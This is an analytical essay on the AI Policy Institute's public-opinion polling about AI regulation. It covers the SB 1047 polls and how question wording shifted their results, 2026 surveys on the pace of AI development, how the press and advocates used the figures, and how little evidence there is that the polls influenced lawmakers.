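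In September Colson and the sceptic Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, agreed on the questions for a new poll. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written from the supporters' side, calls this an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents agree on a fair test together.

| | AIPI, 9 July | Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | Colson and Ball, 13–14 September |
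|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions | Create a state agency; potentially fine small startups tens of millions of dollars | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
| Case for | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons |
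| Case against | Red tape would harm innovation and small developers and drive companies away | Companies could leave, taking investment and jobs | Power could become concentrated in the industry, and open-source AI would suffer |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

The Chamber's question was plainly the worst of these. It gave no reason to support the bill and warned of fines for startups that failed to "implement orders from state bureaucrats", though very few startups could spend $100 million training a model. In the question before it, the Chamber told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. A Democratic strategist told The American Prospect that the question about the bill was a "push question", and Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".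 The Chamber replied that its language on penalties came from the bill. Even after these questions, fewer than half of the respondents opposed the bill.

AIPI's July question was much fairer, though it had flaws. The opponents' case included the claim that supporters were "fear mongering", which sounds more like an insult than an argument. The wording that AIPI agreed with Ball dropped this claim, put the opponents' case first and was clearer about the new state board and the lawsuits. Compared with July, support barely changed, from 59% to 62%, and opposition rose from 20% to 25%. But support in AIPI's own polls had reached 65% and then 70% in August, so support under the agreed wording was eight points lower than in the latest of those polls.

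Support also weakened as the September poll went on. The AI Policy Institute reported that after reading fuller arguments, 54% of respondents agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the poll listed prominent people and groups on each side, including Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Nancy Pelosi, the split was 48% to 33%. The supporters led on every question. A sceptic could reasonably say that opinion was moving against the bill as people learned more, although each question asked something slightly different.

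The July toplines show the effect of leaving out a "not sure" option. Although 59% supported the bill, only 47% thought their representatives should vote for it, and 38% weren't sure. AIPI then asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without listing a "not sure" answer. This time, 60% called it just right and 25% said it wasn't aggressive enough. Many of the people who were unsure about the vote apparently still gave an opinion on how strict the bill was.

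Wording could reverse a result as well as inflate it. When Bold Decision asked whether AI safety policy was best addressed at the federal or state level, 51% chose federal and 25% state. A month later, in the poll by Colson and Ball, 47% thought California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only federal regulation. Supporters of federal and state regulation could each cite one of these results, but both can be true, since people may prefer a national law and still want a state law if Congress doesn't pass one.

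The dispute shows that a one-sided question can cut support for AI regulation by more than half, and that AIPI could write a question whose result changed little after an opponent edited it. It is not a controlled experiment, because the polls covered slightly different groups of Californians over two months of campaigning. It also does not vindicate the 2023 polls. Ball had no part in those, and they mostly asked voters nationwide about broad ideas, such as slowing AI down, rather than about a bill with known provisions. If a sceptic had edited the "slowly and deliberately" question, the result might have changed much more.

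### Opinion in 2026

By 2026, pollsters with no stake in AI policy regularly found that majorities thought AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers a February survey, and YouGov (2026) covers polls from May and June. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), written for AP-NORC, describes late-September interviews with 2,140 adults from AP-NORC's probability-based panel. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two days after those interviews ended, asked instead what AI companies should do.

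| Poll in 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Whether AI is advancing too fast or too slowly | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
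| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Which of four options comes closest to what AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

These polls offered alternatives to the cautious answer, and the AP-NORC respondents had not volunteered for a panel, so the two main objections to AIPI's pace questions don't apply. The polls are strong evidence that most Americans now think AI is moving too fast. They can't confirm AIPI's 2023 percentages, because opinion has probably changed since then. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said "too fast", and the Pew and AP-NORC figures for 2026 were both about 15 points higher, though the samples and wording differed.

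Quinnipiac's question also separates slowing progress from stopping it, whereas AIPI's statement combined the two as "stopped or significantly slowed". Advocates get higher figures for stopping when they ask about it alone. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. Quinnipiac offered both stopping and slowing, and 30% chose stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports in its headline that Americans want "to slow development but not stop it". Many people who tell pollsters they support a pause may only want development to slow.

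Quinnipiac's other results were close to AIPI's from three years earlier. It found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% favoured making the companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% against. In its headline, Quinnipiac reported that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, combining the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. AIPI had combined answers in the same way to get its 76%, but Quinnipiac offered as many unconcerned answers as concerned ones and described the result accurately.

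Later polls support AIPI's findings on pace more strongly than its claim of bipartisan support. In AIPI's May toplines, probably from 2024, more Republicans than Democrats wanted AI to go slower. In YouGov's poll of late May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and in AP-NORC's September poll the figures were 76% and 54%. If Republicans were about a third of AP-NORC's effective sample, their 54% has a margin of error of roughly five points, so it's not certain that most Republicans still agreed.

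## How the polls were used in the press and in politics

AIPI hoped to influence policy by showing politicians that voters wanted AI slowed and regulated. For this to work, journalists or campaigners had to bring the results to lawmakers, and lawmakers had to believe that voters cared enough about AI for it to affect their votes. The publicity is easy to document, but there is much less evidence that the polls influenced lawmakers.

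### Press coverage

AIPI announced in the title of its launch release that it would "Advocate for Responsible AI Policies". The Hill described it as a think tank "aimed at measuring public opinion on AI", and the Washington Examiner called it an "AI-focused think tank". Neither mentioned the advocacy or quoted anyone but Colson. Both reported the sample size and interview dates, but not the answer scale behind the 76% figure on extinction.

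Other outlets reported the figures second-hand. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised a ZDNet story about AIPI's poll in a paragraph, again without mentioning advocacy. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) called the voters "US adults" and reported that 86% "foresee potential AI-triggered catastrophes". That 86% included the third of respondents who had called an accidental catastrophe only "somewhat likely".

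Sigal Samuel of Vox used the poll much as AIPI had intended. In *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* (2023), Samuel told policymakers that their constituents wanted AI to slow down and suggested that knowing this could encourage them to adopt stricter rules. Samuel had published a long argument for slowing AI five months earlier, so the poll supported a case Samuel was already making.

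Samuel and DailyAI both quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic whom DailyAI wrongly called its chief executive. Clark had written in a newsletter that the results appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". His comment helped the poll's credibility because his own company was building the technology. But AIPI had polled only voters, so Clark's view of elite opinion was his own impression. Elites were also divided, since the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction risk that May.

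The most careful early coverage came from POLITICO's technology newsletter. In *AI vs. public opinion*, Schreckinger (2023) reported that AIPI's founders wanted to "push the government to check the grandest ambitions of AI companies", and discussed its September results alongside those of several other pollsters. In a poll by Axios and Morning Consult, a quarter of Americans thought a new federal agency should regulate AI and 14% preferred to leave it to the private sector, whereas AIPI had found 56% in favour of a federal agency. People who support an agency may still prefer another regulator when a pollster offers them one.

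TIME had exclusive access to AIPI's June 2024 poll and told readers that AIPI advocated "a more cautious path". It also repeated two of the 2023 figures without examining them. One was the 83% who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, a figure that doesn't match the recorded answers. The other was the 82% who chose to "go slowly and deliberately", whom TIME described as wanting to slow development "to account for that risk". TIME added that link itself, since AIPI had asked about pace and catastrophe separately.

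### Use by other advocates

Encode Justice, AIPI's partner in the October 2023 poll of Californians, wanted to build support for SB 294, an outline of AI safety rules that Scott Wiener had introduced in the state senate and later followed with SB 1047. In the poll, 74% said AI companies should have to test and certify powerful models, and 7% said they shouldn't. Making companies liable for harm had 63% support and 14% opposition. Colson used the results to tell the legislature that it had "a responsibility to Californians, and to the world" to lead on AI policy.

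AIPI misread one of its own results in that release. It reported that preventing catastrophes such as biological terrorism was a top priority for 71% of Californians, preventing human extinction for 61% and requiring safety audits for 60%. The figures came from MaxDiff, a technique in which respondents choose between two policy goals at a time. AIPI explained in a note that each percentage is how often respondents chose a goal when it was shown. Since they chose one of the two goals each time, the average must be 50%. The 61% for preventing extinction therefore means that respondents chose it somewhat more often than the average goal on AIPI's list. It could have got the same score even if hardly anyone considered it their top priority.

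The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published AIPI's first SB 1047 poll in July 2024. *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* described 59% support as "broad and overwhelming". It also reported 64% support among respondents who worked in the technology industry, without giving the size of that group. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argued that the poll showed how little the campaign against the bill had achieved. A single poll can't show that, because measuring a change in opinion requires at least one earlier poll with the same wording.

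In April 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen included five AIPI polls in a memo, which it summarised in *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*. It listed them alongside surveys by Gallup, Pew and Quinnipiac and did not mention that AIPI was an advocacy group. Public Citizen concluded from the July 2023 poll that Americans reject self-regulation "By a 6-1 Margin". That matches the result of the agree-or-disagree question about executives, but the margin was about three to one when AIPI asked people to choose between government regulation and self-regulation.

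The memo also shows why an advocacy group would want AIPI's polls. Most of the other surveys that Public Citizen cited covered general attitudes or harms such as job losses and deepfakes. AIPI had asked about specific rules, and few other polls measured public support for rules of that sort. In January 2025, for example, 73% of respondents supported requiring a government board to approve advanced models before release.

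### Lawmakers and the veto of SB 1047

None of the news stories and advocacy documents above names a legislator who cited an AIPI poll. Some legislators may have cited one in a hearing or a private meeting, but that would be weak evidence of influence, because politicians often quote polls that support positions they already hold. Better evidence would be a lawmaker changing position after seeing the results, or rewriting a bill to match them.

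SB 1047 is the most useful case because AIPI polled on it repeatedly and California's politicians had to decide whether to enact it. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September, about two weeks after the poll that Colson designed with Dean Ball found 62% support. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses.

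In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Ball, an opponent of the bill, described how it had changed before it reached Newsom. He called a letter from Anthropic one of the "pivotal moments". The company had asked for narrower whistleblower protections and for liability to depend more on actual harm than on breaches of procedure. After late amendments, whether a developer had taken reasonable care would depend largely on how its safety plan compared with those of its peers. Ball also described opposition from investors, startups, academics and open-source developers. A poll showing 60% support for the whole bill could not resolve these groups' detailed objections to particular clauses.

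A lead of more than two to one in AIPI's polls wasn't enough to make Newsom sign the bill. The polls may have reassured some of the legislators who voted for it, but nobody can know how the vote would have gone without them. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. The polls may have contributed to that outcome too, but so may the previous year's negotiations and two more years of public concern about AI.

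### Support without salience

One likely reason is that few people were going to base their vote on AI. AI Impacts noted in September 2023 that fewer than 1% of Americans told Gallup that AI was the most important problem. People also ranked it below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics when pollsters listed several threats together. AIPI had acknowledged in its first release that AI had low salience.

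Backing a popular bill can lose a legislator votes if its opponents are more likely than its supporters to change their vote over it. Suppose 60,000 voters in a district support an AI bill and 20,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a legislator who backs the bill gains 600 votes and loses 1,000. The imbalance in money and attention may be even greater, since a company facing new liability has much more reason to hire lobbyists than a voter who mildly favours the bill.

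Asking people whether an issue is important does little to measure how much it matters to them compared with other issues. In AIPI's May survey, probably from 2024, 37% called AI regulation extremely important and another 37% somewhat important, but they didn't have to rank it against anything else. A January 2024 result that Public Citizen cited has the same problem. In that poll, 76% of voters preferred a local candidate who supported regulating AI because of its risks, but real candidates also differ on prices, immigration and abortion, and usually belong to different parties.

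A more favourable view of AIPI's strategy is that lawmakers have more freedom when few voters are paying attention, and a poll can assure those who already want to regulate AI that they are unlikely to face a backlash. Reassuring lawmakers rather than pressuring them is a more modest role than the one AIPI claimed for its polls in 2023, but it doesn't require voters to care much about AI.

AI carried more political weight by 2026, though much of it came from issues that AIPI had not emphasised. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quoted a note on the midterm elections in which Morgan Stanley analysts saw public opposition becoming "a binding constraint", especially on new data centres. According to Fortune (2026), Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, backed legislation to protect consumers from higher electricity prices caused by data centres. Fortune also linked such moves to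 worries about AI safety, but presented jobs as the issue that mattered most to Americans. Politicians can respond to anger over electricity bills or layoffs without doing anything about the catastrophic risks that AIPI set out to prevent.

AIPI found in June 2026 that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. This is a forecast about politics in general, so it doesn't show how many would base their own vote on AI. The reaction of investors and governors is better evidence that AI had become more important to voters before the midterms, because they had something to lose by misjudging it.

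### AIPI's later polling

AIPI's polling became more closely tied to elections and legislation. In January 2026 it questioned 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts, and in February it questioned 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In both polls, 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" on AI, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation. Mark Beall of AIPI's sister lobbying group, the AI Policy Network, said in AIPI's *New Polling* release that the results were "why we need AI legislation now".

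Polling competitive districts made sense, since politicians in close races have the most reason to worry about a few thousand votes. But AIPI pooled the results. Its margin of error of 2.4 points implies an effective sample of about 1,670 people, or 167 per district if respondents were evenly spread, which gives each district a margin of about 7.6 points. That is precise enough to identify the leading side when the split is 81 to 8, but not to compare districts. The reported figures also measure only what voters preferred, not whether they would abandon a candidate who disagreed.

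Other polls covered specific bills. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reported that 66% of respondents supported and 13% opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would strengthen congressional oversight of advanced chip exports. AIPI also started a free daily email on AI policy, aimed partly at congressional staff, which let it reach lawmakers' offices without relying on the press.

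In 2023, the main message of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) was that voters wanted AI to slow down. But by the summer of 2024, Colson was telling TIME that voters did not see stopping AI as an option and wanted "some third way". A later AIPI release presented voters as backing Elon Musk's approach to AI under the Trump administration, which it described as building infrastructure while managing catastrophic risks. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI's report on its June survey, presented mandatory safety standards as a middle option between a ban and no regulation. Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

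AIPI used eight wordings of its question about federal oversight in that survey, which partly answers the old complaint about its questions. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. That 19-point range is a good reason not to rely on any one wording, and AIPI deserves credit for publishing it. But AIPI wrote all eight versions, so the range may be narrower than if a critic had written some of them.

The questions about data centres show how much the alternative on offer can matter:

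| Choice offered, June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% to 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with guardrails | 38% to 47% |
| Data centres with guardrails, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 73% to 6% |

AIPI concluded that majorities of both parties "accept" a local data centre with guardrails, citing 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans. Those figures appear to come from the last question, which gave people no way to reject a data centre. When they could reject it, a plurality of 47% chose the version with guardrails. The guardrails also included job protections such as retraining, so the fall in support for a ban can't be attributed to AI safety rules alone.

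A later poll covered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge signed by President Trump and six AI companies. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reported that three in four likely voters supported it, including 88% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats. This 28-point gap between the parties was twice the widest in AIPI's June report, a 14-point gap on banning data centres with no AI-specific rules. Trump's involvement is the obvious explanation. Still, most Democrats supported the accord, just as 64% of Republicans had supported Biden's executive order in 2023. The June respondents had preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, so support for the pledge may only mean that voters thought it was better than nothing.

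AIPI now says its purpose is "to inform policymakers, media, and the public" and no longer writes about pressuring lawmakers, though in early 2026 it still wrote about educating policymakers on "the urgent need for public oversight". In November 2026 its home page still showed the July 2023 results, in the present tense and without a date. These results had 62% of people concerned about AI and 21% excited, although AIPI's June survey had found 56% and 18%.
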